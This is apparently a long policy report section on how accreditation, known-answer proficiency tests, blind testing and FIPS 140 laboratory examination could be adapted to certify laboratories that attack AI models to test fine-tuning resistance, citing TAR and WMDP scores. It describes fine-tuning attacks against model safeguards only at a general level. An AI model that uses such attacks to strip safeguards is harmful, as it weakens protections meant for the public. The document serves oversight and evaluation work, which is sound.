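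Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people repeat a test under the same conditions. It is useful for a single attack, as repeating the TAR attacks with new random seeds showed, but it is a poor measure of the quality of a whole search. A laboratory that never broke any model would have perfect repeatability, and two weak laboratories could always agree.

Under the standard, testing laboratories must evaluate measurement uncertainty, and NATA notes that they may estimate it from theory or experience when a rigorous calculation isn't possible. Sampling error is easy to calculate for the biosecurity part of WMDP, which has 1,273 questions. If these are a sample of the questions that an examiner could have asked, a score of 31% has a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way, which leaves it under the certificate's ceiling of 35%. A score of 34% would be inconclusive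 because its margin would extend above the ceiling. Scores can vary much more between runs, by around 15 points for one of the attacks on TAR.

Neither margin accounts for the possibility that a different attack would have done better. A report could correctly give the score as "31%, plus or minus 2.5 points" for the attacks the laboratory ran, and a reader could still think the margin applies to all attacks. The laboratory should therefore report the success rate from its validation separately, with the number and kinds of models used to measure it.

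Traceability links a measurement to an accepted reference through a documented chain of calibrations. A kitchen scale traces back to the international definition of the kilogram. If no such unit exists for what is being measured, the standard requires a link to another appropriate reference. A laboratory that tests fine-tuning resistance could record the exact versions of the question set, the scoring program and the weights it received. The scoring program matters because two scorers can rate the same model quite differently, as they did in TamperBench. But there is no accepted reference for the strength of an attack, so a laboratory cannot calibrate its attackers.

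### Can the standard cover an open-ended search?

The standard fits most easily where a laboratory follows a written procedure and gets about the same answer each time, but a search for a new attack has no fixed procedure. Leaman and Hackett define competence partly as the ability to test "in accordance with the specified standards", and a laboratory could do that perfectly with a weak list of attacks. The standard also makes improvising harder. According to NATA, a laboratory may depart from its method only if it documents and justifies the departure, someone authorizes it, and the customer accepts it. In the invented example, the customer is the developer, who has a reason to refuse.

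A laboratory can avoid much of this by making the search part of the method. The method might require six named attacks, followed by at least 80 hours of work on new ones, with a log of every idea and its result. The developer would accept these terms in the contract before testing began. An assessor could then check whether the laboratory put in the hours and kept the log, but would find it much harder to check whether the ideas were any good.

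Security testing already has some of these difficulties. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (Gatri et al., 2026) studies how one accredited laboratory in Tunisia dealt with them. It examines the laboratory's assessment of a product against a European security standard for connected consumer devices. The draft assessment marked 40 of the 41 applicable provisions "inconclusive" and one "fail". After review, 38 were passes, one was a fail and two were still inconclusive.

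Gatri and colleagues attribute the change mainly to better evidence and clearer decision rules, and less to additional testing. Reviewers had asked for clarification on 12 provisions, and the final notes cited specific evidence for ten of them. The rules also moved one provision from inconclusive to fail, because the draft had treated a mandatory requirement as one the product didn't claim to meet.

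The study shows that a laboratory can manage non-numerical verdicts under ISO/IEC 17025. It doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because nobody independently tested the product to check whether the 37 provisions that changed from inconclusive to pass should have passed. Gatri also founded the laboratory. The study describes one case and makes no claim about other laboratories.

The laboratory's own accreditation assessment found unclear responsibilities for signing reports, missing records for a cloud provider, and reissued reports that kept their old numbers. It also found that the laboratory was using an unsuitable measure to compare its results with another laboratory's. The measure was the normalized error, which divides the difference between two measurements by their combined uncertainty, but the laboratory's results were passes and fails. Gatri and colleagues note that the findings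 were minor and concerned management more than the running of tests. With only one laboratory, it is impossible to tell whether this is because the testers were good or because the assessment wasn't designed to evaluate them.

The most useful idea for fine-tuning is treating "inconclusive" as a legitimate verdict. Gatri and colleagues argue that keeping it prevents false passes when the evidence is insufficient. A fine-tuning laboratory could record a fail when any attack within the budget breaks the model, and a pass only when it has completed the agreed search using methods validated on similar safeguards. If the safeguard is too new for such methods to exist, or if training runs kept crashing, the verdict would be inconclusive. Developers would dislike paying for such a result, which is a good reason to set the rule in the contract.

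### Judgment and the inspection standard

Accreditation bodies already accredit work that depends on judgment. The European laboratories that attack IT products under the EUCC scheme hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17020, covers bodies that carry out inspections. ISO (2026) published a new edition in March and describes inspection as examining an item and deciding whether it meets requirements. An elevator inspector, for instance, decides whether a worn cable is still acceptable. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 17020 vs ISO/IEC 17024* notes that inspection bodies often rely more on professional judgment than on purely measurable data.

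Accreditation bodies look at different things when they assess inspection rather than testing. A2LA, an American accreditation body, writes in *Inspector Monitoring from an ISO/IEC 17020 Perspective* (2025) that materials test results rely heavily on traceable equipment, while inspections depend more on the competence and qualifications of the staff. IAF and ILAC (2023), two international associations of accreditation bodies, state that regular reassessments check whether inspection bodies can still demonstrate "practical competence and sound judgement".

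The new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 is fairly specific about how to manage judgment. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), an inspection body must determine what competence its staff need, including for professional judgment where the work requires it. New inspectors first work under a mentor. Competent colleagues then monitor them regularly, and somebody must watch each inspector carry out an inspection unless other evidence sufficiently shows that the inspector is still competent. ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to monitor their staff, but NATA's summary of that standard includes no comparable duty to watch each tester at work.

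The inspection standard also classifies inspection bodies by independence. The new edition has two categories, type A and type non-A, down from three. A similar label would help readers of reports on fine-tuning resistance, who can't tell from ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation alone whether the laboratory belongs to the developer.

ISO/IEC 17025 is probably still the best standard for a laboratory that tests fine-tuning resistance, because the laboratory mostly runs attacks and measures their results. For staff who search for new attacks, an accreditation body could add the inspection standard's rules on mentoring and observation. But observing them would be less informative than observing an inspector. An inspector knows which defects can occur, and the observer can usually examine the same item and see what the inspector missed. Nobody has a complete list of the defects in a new safeguard. If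 a fine-tuning attack failed, an observer would see the same training runs and low score whether the model was strong or the attacker was weak. To tell which, the observer would have to know beforehand that the model could be broken.

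## Proficiency testing with known answers

In a proficiency test, the examiner knows the correct result, which an observer of a failed attack does not. The examiner sends the laboratory a test item, called a known-answer sample, without revealing the correct result, then compares the laboratory's result with the correct one.

Two international standards cover these tests. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organizations that run them, called providers, including impartiality and access to competent staff. ISO 13528 covers the statistics. Providers can obtain accreditation themselves, and ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* gave accredited providers until 31 May 2026 to move to the current edition.

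### How a round works

A round is one cycle of sending out samples and scoring the results. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round that the US Food and Drug Administration ran for 14 veterinary laboratories. The organizers took liver from healthy cattle, blended it to make the portions alike, and added lead. They picked three portions at random and measured each twice. The six results ranged from 15.89 to 16.87 micrograms of lead per gram, close enough for the organizers to treat the portions as identical.

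Without this check, a laboratory could get a bad score just for receiving an unusual portion. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) recommends that the variation between portions be less than 30% of the spread that the scheme allows in laboratories' results. At that limit, differences between portions widen the spread of scores by less than 5%. The protocol warns that the check can miss unusual portions, because providers can afford to test only a few.

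The provider next fixes the assigned value, which is its best estimate of the correct result, and keeps it secret until the deadline. For the liver it was 16.35, the average of the six measurements. Under the protocol, laboratories must use their routine methods, and the provider rejects late results. It also allows no corrections, because a laboratory that measures well but copies down the wrong number would still give its customer a wrong answer.

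The veterinary laboratories each received a description of sick calves, an image of damaged brain tissue, and samples of brain and liver, and had to decide what to test for. Thirteen of the 14 correctly diagnosed lead poisoning. The other had technical problems and sent its sample to an outside laboratory, which reported 0.24 micrograms of lead per gram of dried tissue. The participant relied on that result and ruled out lead. Two other participants that reported results for dried tissue found 55 and 66 micrograms per gram, and the organizers asked for an investigation into the cause of the error.

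In most chemistry proficiency tests, laboratories are told in advance which substance to measure. A laboratory that tests fine-tuning resistance has to choose its own attacks, so a proficiency test that told it which attack to use would leave out the hardest part of the job.

### The z-score

Providers usually convert a numerical result into a z-score:

> z = (x − assigned value) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result and σ is the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, a measure of the acceptable spread in results. Under the conventional limits in ISO (2022), a score more than 2 away from zero is a reason to look for possible causes, and a score 3 or more away calls for corrective action.

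If a laboratory's errors are unbiased and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, about 5% of its scores will fall outside ±2 and about 0.3% outside ±3. A laboratory that reports 20 independent results therefore has a 64% chance of getting at least one score outside ±2, so a single score of 2.3 isn't alarming.

Tkachenko and colleagues didn't calculate z-scores, but their figures show how the score depends on σ. One laboratory reported 11 micrograms of lead per gram, and the assigned value was 16.35. If σ is 10% of the assigned value, or 1.635, the score is (11 − 16.35) / 1.635 = −3.3, which calls for corrective action. If σ is 20%, the score is −1.6, which is acceptable. The organizers accepted the result. That seems right for a diagnosis, since toxicologists start to worry at about 5 micrograms per gram and would reach the same conclusion at 11 or 16.

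The right σ therefore depends on what people will use the result for. Some schemes instead calculate σ from the spread of the participants' results. Thompson and colleagues advise against this because about 95% of participants then get an acceptable score in every round, even if they all perform badly.

### Where the correct answer comes from

The assigned value may come from the way the provider prepared the sample, from a reference laboratory's measurement, or from the participants' own results.

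A provider that prepares a sample by adding a known amount of lead to clean liver can calculate the correct result, so the answer doesn't depend on anybody's skill at finding it. However, ISO (2015) warns that pure material added to a natural sample is often easier to extract than the same substance occurring there naturally. A laboratory could therefore recover all the added lead and still miss some of the lead in a poisoned animal. A weakness that an examiner plants in an AI model could similarly be too easy to find.

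Errors can also occur when test samples are prepared. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, tests its own analysts with samples prepared by its quality staff. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the staff once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs, and the answer key was wrong. Another time, a cigarette dipped in PCP carried too little of the drug for the analyst to detect. An examiner who didn't recheck these samples might have blamed the analysts.

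A reference laboratory can measure samples that nobody could prepare to order, such as tissue from a poisoned animal. It has to be more reliable than the laboratories it helps to judge, and the extra work is expensive. For fine-tuning resistance, it could supply the known answer only for models whose resistance it overcomes.

The consensus of participants is usually a median or a similar average that extreme results don't distort much. Thompson and colleagues call it the most widely used source of assigned values. It costs almost nothing, and long experience in chemistry shows that it is usually very close to reliable reference values. They think a whole group rarely shares a bias, except when the group is small and everyone uses the same method. With fewer than about 15 participants, the consensus is also too uncertain for the scores to mean much.

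When most laboratories share a bias, scoring against their consensus can penalize the accurate ones. Suppose a liver contains 16 micrograms of lead per gram, and 18 of 20 laboratories use a method that recovers only 70% of it. They report about 11.2, while the other two use a better method and report 16. The consensus is 11.2, and if σ is 10% of that, the 18 inaccurate laboratories score close to 0, while the two accurate ones score 4.3 and have to explain their results. ISO points out that the stated uncertainty of the consensus doesn't reflect this kind of bias. Its standard's remedy is to compare the consensus with an independent value, if a reliable one exists, and investigate any large difference.

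When laboratories test a model by attacking it, they can all agree on the wrong answer. Suppose ten laboratories each miss 20% of breakable models. If their misses were unrelated, all ten would miss only about one breakable model in ten million. If they all run the same published attacks and fail on the same models, all ten will miss one in five. The consensus will then be that those models are resistant, and no calculation based on the laboratories' results could reveal the error.

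If ten laboratories failed to break a model and an eleventh succeeded, the eleventh would look like the outlier, even though its working attack would prove the other ten wrong. Judging laboratories by consensus works worst in a small group that relies on the same published methods, and laboratories that test fine-tuning resistance would probably be such a group. The provider of a proficiency test should therefore start with a model for which it already has a working attack.

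### Scoring yes-or-no results

Many tests don't produce the numerical result that a z-score requires. They may only show whether a specimen contains a bacterium, or whether an attack within the budget breaks a model. *Survey on performance evaluation in non-quantitative Proficiency Testing* (Mancin, van Putten and Tiikkainen, 2024) covers 67 providers of tests without numerical results. Yes-or-no tests were the most common kind, and their providers most often determined the correct answer from where the sample came from or how it was made.

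Beavis, Wilson and Sykes note that these tests have no universally accepted equivalent of the z-score. They propose "a-scores", which work like z-scores but use the binomial distribution. This distribution gives the probability of each possible number of correct answers when every answer has the same chance of being right.

Suppose a competent laboratory finds 90% of planted faults. Out of 20, it should find 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.34. A laboratory that finds 14 has a z-score of about −3.0, which calls for corrective action under the usual limits. But a competent laboratory would find 14 or fewer about 1.1% of the time, roughly eight times the probability of a z-score of −3 or lower under a normal distribution. With so few samples, it is better to calculate the exact binomial probability.

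Samples also differ in difficulty. Bläul and Uhlig (2014), in *Qualitative PT data analysis with easy-to-interpret scores*, describe a test in which 28 laboratories looked for dangerous bacteria in nine samples. All 28 found the bacteria in two of the samples, but nine missed them in the hardest one.

The same presentation shows why this matters for scoring. If laboratories have a 50% chance of identifying each of 12 bacteria, 96% of them will get between three and nine right. If six of the bacteria are very easy (a 95% chance) and six very hard (a 5% chance), the average is still six, but 95% of laboratories will get between five and seven right. A laboratory with four correct answers would look ordinary in the first case and unusually weak in the second. A provider therefore has to know how hard its samples are to judge what score is normal.

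Thompson and colleagues warn that a combined score may obscure an analysis that a laboratory repeatedly gets wrong. For example, a fine-tuning laboratory might always break models that rely on refusal but never recover knowledge that a developer had tried to remove. If four-fifths of the samples relied on refusal and the rest on knowledge removal, the laboratory would score 80%, but its reports on knowledge removal would be worthless. The provider should report a separate result for each kind of safeguard.

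Most yes-or-no panels also need samples whose correct answer is "no", because otherwise a laboratory could get a perfect score by always answering "yes". This is less of a problem with attacks on models, since the examiner can rerun any attack the laboratory claims succeeded.

### What a small panel can show

A perfect score on a few samples is weak evidence of competence. A laboratory that finds 80% of the faults that examiners plant, for example in a cryptographic module, will find every fault in a set of ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107).

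The calculation also works in the other direction. If a laboratory's true miss rate is m, its chance of getting all n samples right is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for m gives an upper bound on the miss rate:

> m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true miss rate were higher than this bound, the laboratory would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. The last column of the table again starts from a 50% chance that a new model is breakable. It shows the chance that remains after the laboratory fails to break the model, if the laboratory's miss rate is as high as the bound allows.

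| Samples, all correct | Chance of this score for a laboratory that misses 20% | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Reader's estimate that the new model is breakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 45% | 31% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% | 21% |
| 20 | 1% | 14% | 12% |
| 59 | less than 0.001% | 5% | 5% |

A provider of fine-tuning tests might be able to afford only five samples. Even a laboratory that correctly identifies all five as breakable could still miss nearly half of all breakable models, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 5% would take 59 samples, all correctly identified.

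If the examiner required a perfect score on a large panel, good laboratories would often fail. A laboratory that misses only 2% of faults would get all 59 right 30% of the time. The examiner could allow one miss, but would then need 93 samples to keep the bound at 5%, and the same laboratory would still pass only 44% of the time.

These figures assume that each sample is an independent trial and that the samples resemble the laboratory's future work. Twenty models might represent only five kinds of weakness, with four models of each kind. If a laboratory that can find one weakness of a kind can find them all, the panel amounts to five trials, and the upper bound is 45% instead of 14%.

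An examiner can add up results over several rounds, but at five samples a year, reaching 59 would take almost 12 years. By then the people who earned the early scores may have left.

### Declared and blind tests

Most proficiency tests are declared, meaning the laboratory knows that the sample comes from an examiner. In a blind test, the sample arrives as ordinary customer work. A declared test can show what a laboratory is able to do, but a blind test also gives evidence about how hard it tries on a routine job.

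Laboratories show their scores to customers and accreditation assessors, and Thompson and colleagues say this pushes analysts to excel in the test instead of following their routine. They add that providers can rarely detect or prevent this extra effort. Tkachenko and colleagues write that a chemist who learns which substance the test will cover can clean and tune the instruments, prepare fresh calibration standards and take special care with the glassware. None of this is cheating, but customers' samples may not get the same treatment.

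Evidence that laboratories do better when they know they are being tested goes back to a 1977 national study of forensic laboratories. According to Hundl and colleagues, the organizers sent out declared samples along with blind ones that resembled routine submissions, and the results suggested that laboratories missed findings and reported false ones more often on the blind samples. Methods and instruments have changed a great deal since then, so the study is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size today.

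Collusion is another risk, since laboratories that receive identical samples can compare answers. Thompson and colleagues suggest that providers occasionally send out more than one material in a round and avoid reusing recognizable ones. They describe no actual cases, so it is hard to say how common collusion is. *Multicenter External Quality Assessment Program for PCR Detection of Mycobacterium ulcerans* describes another precaution, used in a scheme for detecting the bacterium that causes Buruli ulcer. The organizers coded the specimens in a different order for each panel, so copying another laboratory's answers would have produced the wrong results.

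### The Houston blind program

The Houston center began blind testing in 2015, in addition to the declared tests that its accreditation requires. Its quality staff aim for blind samples to equal about 5% of each section's casework. They invent a suspect, choose a real street address, and submit the request in the name of a police officer who has agreed to this. For fingerprint cases, the center entered volunteers' prints into the local database under false names.

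Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the staff submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901, all satisfactorily. In 40 of these cases, firearms examiners knew they were checking a colleague's work without seeing the conclusions. Analysts recognized 51 of the other 861 as tests, or about 6%. The rate was higher for seized drugs, at 31 of 284, or 11%.

Analysts recognized some of the test samples from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the staff began to write with their non-dominant hand. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner recognized a gun from the center's own collection. The center gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for correctly identifying a test sample and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess, partly to encourage them to report their suspicions.

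The 901 results came from several very different kinds of work. Treating them as a single kind of test would give a 95% upper bound of 0.33% on the rate of unsatisfactory results. The bound is 0.8% for toxicology alone, with 381 completed samples, and 11% for ordinary blind firearms cases, with only 25.

The perfect record also depends on what the center counted as satisfactory. In one case, an analyst only partially captured text messages from a phone. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a request for fingerprint processing, and their work on the drugs made the processing impossible. The center changed its procedures after both cases but didn't record either as unsatisfactory. The program exposed faults in case handling that a declared test of one analytical step would probably have missed.

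The firearms results show how much can depend on the treatment of "inconclusive" answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 blind cases reported between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun had fired them. They never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" for 119 of the 386 true matches (31%) and 106 of the 143 true non-matches (74%), or 43% of all comparisons that had a definite correct answer. The paper's figure of 40.3% is lower because its total includes 29 items that were unfit for comparison.

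The center accepts an inconclusive answer if it is technically sound, and it had deliberately included poor-quality bullets and guns of the same type. Many of the inconclusive answers were probably right, since an examiner shouldn't guess. But an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would never make a false match, so a low error rate is hard to interpret without the share of definite answers. The same applies to a fine-tuning laboratory that can report "inconclusive" when it fails to break a model. An accreditor should count those answers separately and check whether the laboratory gives them on models that a competent attacker could break.

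Blind testing takes considerable money and staff time. Houston spent about $16,000 on its first 400 tubes of blood with known alcohol levels, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a program needs at least two full-time staff. Blind testing also needs cooperative customers, so a blind test of a fine-tuning laboratory would require a developer willing to submit the examiner's model as its own.

The small number of jobs may be a bigger obstacle. Houston's toxicology section handled enough cases to receive 14 blind samples a month at the 5% rate. At the same rate, a fine-tuning laboratory that tested 12 models a year would receive one about every 20 months and would need 98 years to reach 59 samples. An examiner would have to accept a much higher share of blind samples or rely mostly on declared ones.

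### Do participation and accreditation improve results?

There is little evidence that frequent testing makes laboratories better. Thompson and colleagues knew of only one reliable study of frequency, in which going from three to six rounds a year had no significant effect on performance. This doesn't show that testing is useless, since the laboratories were already taking part three times a year.

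*Five-Year Experience of the Groupe de Recherche Action en Santé (GRAS)* reports that a clinical laboratory in Burkina Faso sustained high performance over five years of proficiency tests. The paper credits such tests with improving technologists' skill at diagnosing malaria parasites. Because the study covers one laboratory and has no comparison group, it cannot easily separate the effect of the tests from that of training, experience or good management.

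Both Houston papers cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing can reduce error rates by as much as 46%, depending on bias and on the penalties analysts face. The Houston results can't confirm this, because the center reported no unsatisfactory results and had no comparison group without blind tests.

None of these studies compares accredited laboratories with unaccredited ones. Such a comparison would be difficult to interpret. Laboratories that seek accreditation may already be better, and accredited forensic laboratories have to take proficiency tests, which makes it hard to separate the effects of accreditation from those of testing.

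Confidentiality rules also make it hard for outsiders to compare laboratories. Under ISO/IEC 17043, the provider must keep participants' identities confidential unless the participant or customer agrees otherwise. Thompson and colleagues would let a laboratory show its own scores to clients and accreditation bodies, but the laboratory could then show only the good ones. A certification body that relies on a laboratory's record should ask for the results of every round the laboratory entered.

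## How cryptographic laboratories are examined under FIPS 140

Laboratories must pass a known-answer test before they can test cryptographic products for the US and Canadian governments. FIPS 140 is the US federal standard for these products, which it calls cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys, such as a smart card or a code library inside a larger product. The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which has four security levels. Federal agencies must use validated modules. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) treats data encrypted by any other module as "unprotected plaintext".

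The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, is the certification body. It reviews the laboratories' reports and issues the certificates. NVLAP accredits the laboratories, but CMVP staff do much of the technical examination and recommend an accreditation decision.

*NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022), usually known as Handbook 150-17, sets out the rules for accreditation, which add to those of ISO/IEC 17025. This edition was still current in March 2026, with several amendments, according to NIST's *NVLAP Handbooks and Lab Bulletins*. Two international documents cover similar ground, ISO/IEC 19896-2 for the competence of individual testers and ISO/IEC TS 23532-2 for that of their laboratories.

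### The exam and the site visit

After NVLAP approves an applicant's management documents, at least two of the applicant's staff must pass an exam before NVLAP will schedule a visit. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Validation Program (CVP) Certification Exam Information* (2016), candidates register through their laboratory, and an outside organization administers the exam. It has about 100 questions in six areas, including physical security, algorithms and key management. A candidate who fails learns the score for each failed area and can try again.

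Anyone who passes becomes a certified tester, with no further requirement. Only certified testers may test modules, except that a trainee may do so if a certified tester is present and takes responsibility for the results. Anyone who signs reports for the laboratory must also pass.

An exam of this length measures knowledge fairly well. If the questions are a fair sample of the subject, someone who knows 80% of it will usually score between 72% and 88%. The score for a single area is much less precise. With about 17 questions in each, the same person could easily get anything from 60% to 100%. But a written exam can't show how well the candidate can take a module apart.

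The visit usually lasts two or three days and involves at least two assessors. They question the staff, individually or as a group, and watch how the team works together and how knowledge is spread among its members. This would matter in a small fine-tuning laboratory, where one gifted attacker could make the whole team look competent. For internal audits, Moore and colleagues also require an outside expert to audit any part of the testing that only one employee understands.

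Supervisors must observe and evaluate every tester each year, much as the inspection standard requires for inspectors.

The assessors also check the laboratory's equipment. For hardware modules, this includes tools for prying off covers, testing locks and removing protective coatings. At the highest security level, it also includes drills and chemical solvents. The laboratories use this equipment to attack products, but mostly in ways listed in the test requirements.

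### The proficiency artifact

The known-answer test uses what Moore and colleagues call a proficiency artifact, a module that the CMVP has built with one or more deliberate faults. The laboratory normally receives it at the end of the first site visit and must find the faults, document them and identify the requirement that each violates.

The CMVP may also leave the artifact's documents incomplete, so that testers must notice what is missing and request it, as they would with a real vendor. The laboratory then writes a full test report and submits it to the CMVP using the software it would use for a customer's module.

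A fault can be tied to a requirement because the testing standard, ISO/IEC 24759, breaks the requirements into assertions, which are statements that must be true of the module. Under each assertion, the standard lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take.

The real artifacts are confidential, so this example is invented. Suppose one assertion is that an operator can erase every unprotected key, and the artifact's documents describe a command for doing so. The tester runs the command, inspects the memory and finds that one key is still there. The tester would then cite the assertion in the report and record a failure. The test would be harder if the documents never mentioned that key, because the tester would first have to discover from the source code that it existed.

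Requiring the laboratory to name the requirement that each fault breaks also discourages guessing. A laboratory could catch every planted fault by reporting 200 suspicions, but it would have to match each one to an assertion, and the examiner could see which were wrong.

The laboratory knows that the artifact is a test, so its performance is weak evidence of how much effort its staff put into a routine job. The laboratory also sets its own timetable, provided that it completes the whole application within a year. Because the artifact is only one module, even finding every fault in it is weak evidence of competence.

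### Checks after accreditation

A laboratory must have at least two certified testers throughout its accreditation. They retake the exam every four years, or sooner after a major change such as a new version of FIPS 140. The laboratory must report changes in personnel within 30 days, and NVLAP may suspend it if key people leave without adequate replacements. The CMVP can also send the laboratory another artifact at any time.

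The laboratory must also keep submitting test reports. The 2022 handbook required at least three in two years, but NIST's *Change to the minimum number of vendor product test report submissions* (2024) raised the minimum to two every 12 months. There is no minimum in the first year.

NVLAP and the CMVP treat these ordinary reports as ongoing proficiency tests. This is a loose use of the term, because nobody knows the correct result for a customer's module in advance. A CMVP reviewer can spot missing evidence, contradictory claims, or a failure to follow guidance. But if the testers overlooked a fault and wrote a complete, consistent report, the reviewer may have no way to detect it.

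Deficient reports earn penalty points, which NIST's manual sets out roughly as follows:

| Points | Kind of problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Extra work for the CMVP without an error | An unusually complex module |
| 1 | Basic process error | Missing paperwork |
| 2–3 | Significant quality error | Technical claims that are incomplete or inconsistent |
| 4 | Severe process error or misuse | An unfinished report submitted as a placeholder |
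| 5 | Security fault or misrepresentation | A security flaw in the submitted module |

When a laboratory reaches 6 points, the CMVP suggests that it recheck its reports still waiting for review. If it reaches 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends that NVLAP suspend its accreditation for module testing. The two-year period used to follow the laboratory's accreditation cycles, but NIST (2023) changed it to a rolling period, and NVLAP now receives a monthly report of every laboratory's points.

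Only the five-point category comes close to penalizing a false pass. Two overlooked security flaws would give a laboratory 10 points, which is not enough for suspension unless the CMVP adds more for the repeat offense. Twelve missing documents could be enough, even if the laboratory had never overlooked a flaw. The limit is also the same however many reports a laboratory submits. A laboratory that submits four reports in two years can average 2.75 points per report and stay under the limit, while one that submits 60 must average less than 0.2.

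After a module is validated, a competitor, an academic or a potential buyer can write to the CMVP to argue that it fails to meet a specific requirement. The CMVP sends the complaint to the laboratory that tested the module, considers the laboratory's answer and decides whether the complaint has merit. NIST allows the CMVP to give points for missed faults found this way.

The CMVP also sees a one-sided sample of each laboratory's work. A laboratory that finds a fault reports it to the vendor, who has to correct the module, and the CMVP gets a report only once the laboratory believes the module conforms. If fine-tuning tests worked like this, the certification body would see only failed attacks, which reveal least about the attackers' skill. It should therefore also ask for the record of earlier versions, because a laboratory that broke two versions of a model before passing the third has given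 some evidence of ability.

### Known answers for products and for laboratories

A laboratory must be accredited to test algorithms before it can apply to test modules. Algorithm testing also uses known answers. A separate validation program supplies inputs to the vendor's version of an encryption algorithm and compares the outputs with the correct ones. For a given key and block of data, a standard encryption function has exactly one correct output, so any other output proves that the vendor made a mistake.

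This is a known-answer test of the product. The laboratory has to run it properly but needs no particular skill at finding faults, because the comparison reveals them. With the proficiency artifact, the examiner already knows the product's faults and checks whether the laboratory can find them.

In AI testing, it is easy to confuse a test of the model with a test of the laboratory, because a question set such as WMDP comes with an answer key. Scoring a model against that key measures the model, and a laboratory could score many models without error yet be unable to defeat the fine-tuning resistance of any of them.

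An accreditation body could accredit these skills separately, as NVLAP does. Measuring a model's score could be one scope of accreditation, and searching for attacks could be another that requires the first. Under NVLAP's rules, a laboratory whose algorithm-testing accreditation is suspended also loses the scopes that depend on it. The same rule would make sense for fine-tuning, since nobody should trust the result of an attack if the laboratory can't score the attacked model correctly.

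### Calibrating the equipment for an attack

At security levels 3 and 4, laboratories can also seek accreditation for testing resistance to side-channel attacks. These attacks recover a secret key by measuring a module while it works, without opening it. A chip might draw slightly more power when it processes a 1 than a 0, or take slightly longer. Moore and colleagues expect testers to know about timing attacks and power analysis, and to have an oscilloscope, suitable probes and a shielded enclosure.

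The quality of the equipment matters because the signal can be tiny. Suppose the difference in power is 1 unit, and the random noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 20. The tester takes n measurements of each kind and compares the averages. The standard error of the difference is

> 20 × √(2/n)

With 1,000 measurements of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9, so a difference of 1 can't be distinguished from noise. With 20,000, the standard error is 0.2, and the same difference is five standard errors. If a poor probe doubles the noise, 20,000 measurements put the difference at only 2.5 standard errors, which is below the threshold of a strict test. The laboratory would need 80,000 to detect it as clearly as before. If it stopped at 20,000, it might pass a leaky chip without realizing that the probe was poor.

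The standard for such equipment is ISO/IEC 20085. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *IT Security techniques* (2019), specifies tools that attack a module by collecting and analyzing its signals. The second part, ISO/IEC's *IT Security techniques* (2020), specifies how to calibrate those tools. The calibration uses the test metrics from ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2016), which determine whether a module conforms at levels 3 and 4.

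This is the closest precedent for calibrating an attack. In principle, a laboratory could measure a device with a known leak, count the measurements needed to detect the leak, and work out the smallest leak it would notice in a normal test. A failed attack would then be evidence that any leak is smaller than that, much as a chemist's failure to find pesticide is evidence that any residue is below the test's known limit of detection.

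A fine-tuning laboratory could calibrate part of its work against a published reference result. An examiner could publish a model, an attack with fixed settings, and the range of scores the attack should produce, say 60% to 66% after 1,000 steps. A laboratory that reached only 45% would know that something was wrong with its training code or data. It should repeat the check whenever it updates its software, as Moore and colleagues require laboratories to retest a tool fully after any change. The check would catch the kind of unreliable training code that Qi and colleagues replaced when they re-examined TAR.

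Calibration wouldn't catch a tester's lack of ideas. Some chips split each secret value into random parts, so that their average power consumption no longer depends on the secret. A well-calibrated probe still picks up the useful signals, but the tester has to think of combining measurements from different moments. This limitation is greater for fine-tuning tests. Much of the noise in a side-channel test comes from the equipment and stays about the same from one chip to the next, whereas a training setup that breaks one safeguard may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the setup.

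### What an examiner of fine-tuning laboratories could borrow

The artifact is the most useful part of the program to copy, but its results would be harder to interpret for fine-tuning resistance. FIPS 140 testers work through a list of assertions. A certificate of fine-tuning resistance makes a single claim, that no attack within the budget works, and nobody can break that claim into a complete list of steps. Finding every fault in a FIPS 140 artifact shows that a laboratory can recognize violations of written rules, and breaking a model with a published attack shows that it knows the literature and can run the code. Neither result is much evidence that the laboratory could invent an attack on an unfamiliar safeguard.

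An examiner could get closer by using a weakness that no published attack exploits and asking the laboratory to explain why its own attack worked. The explanation would serve the same purpose as naming the broken assertion. Qi and colleagues found their new attack on TAR through this kind of diagnosis, which is more likely to help with the next model than a lucky choice of settings. However, the examiner can use only weaknesses it has already discovered.

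The tester exam would be easy to adapt. Candidates could look at the record of a failed training run and say whether the safeguard had held or the attack had been set up badly. Four years between exams would be too long in a field that changes this fast. An exam would still be poor evidence of practical skill, so the laboratory should also have to attack a new sample model whenever its main attackers leave. Under FIPS 140, a laboratory doesn't automatically have to test another artifact when the people who found the first one's faults leave, as long as it still has enough certified and competent staff.

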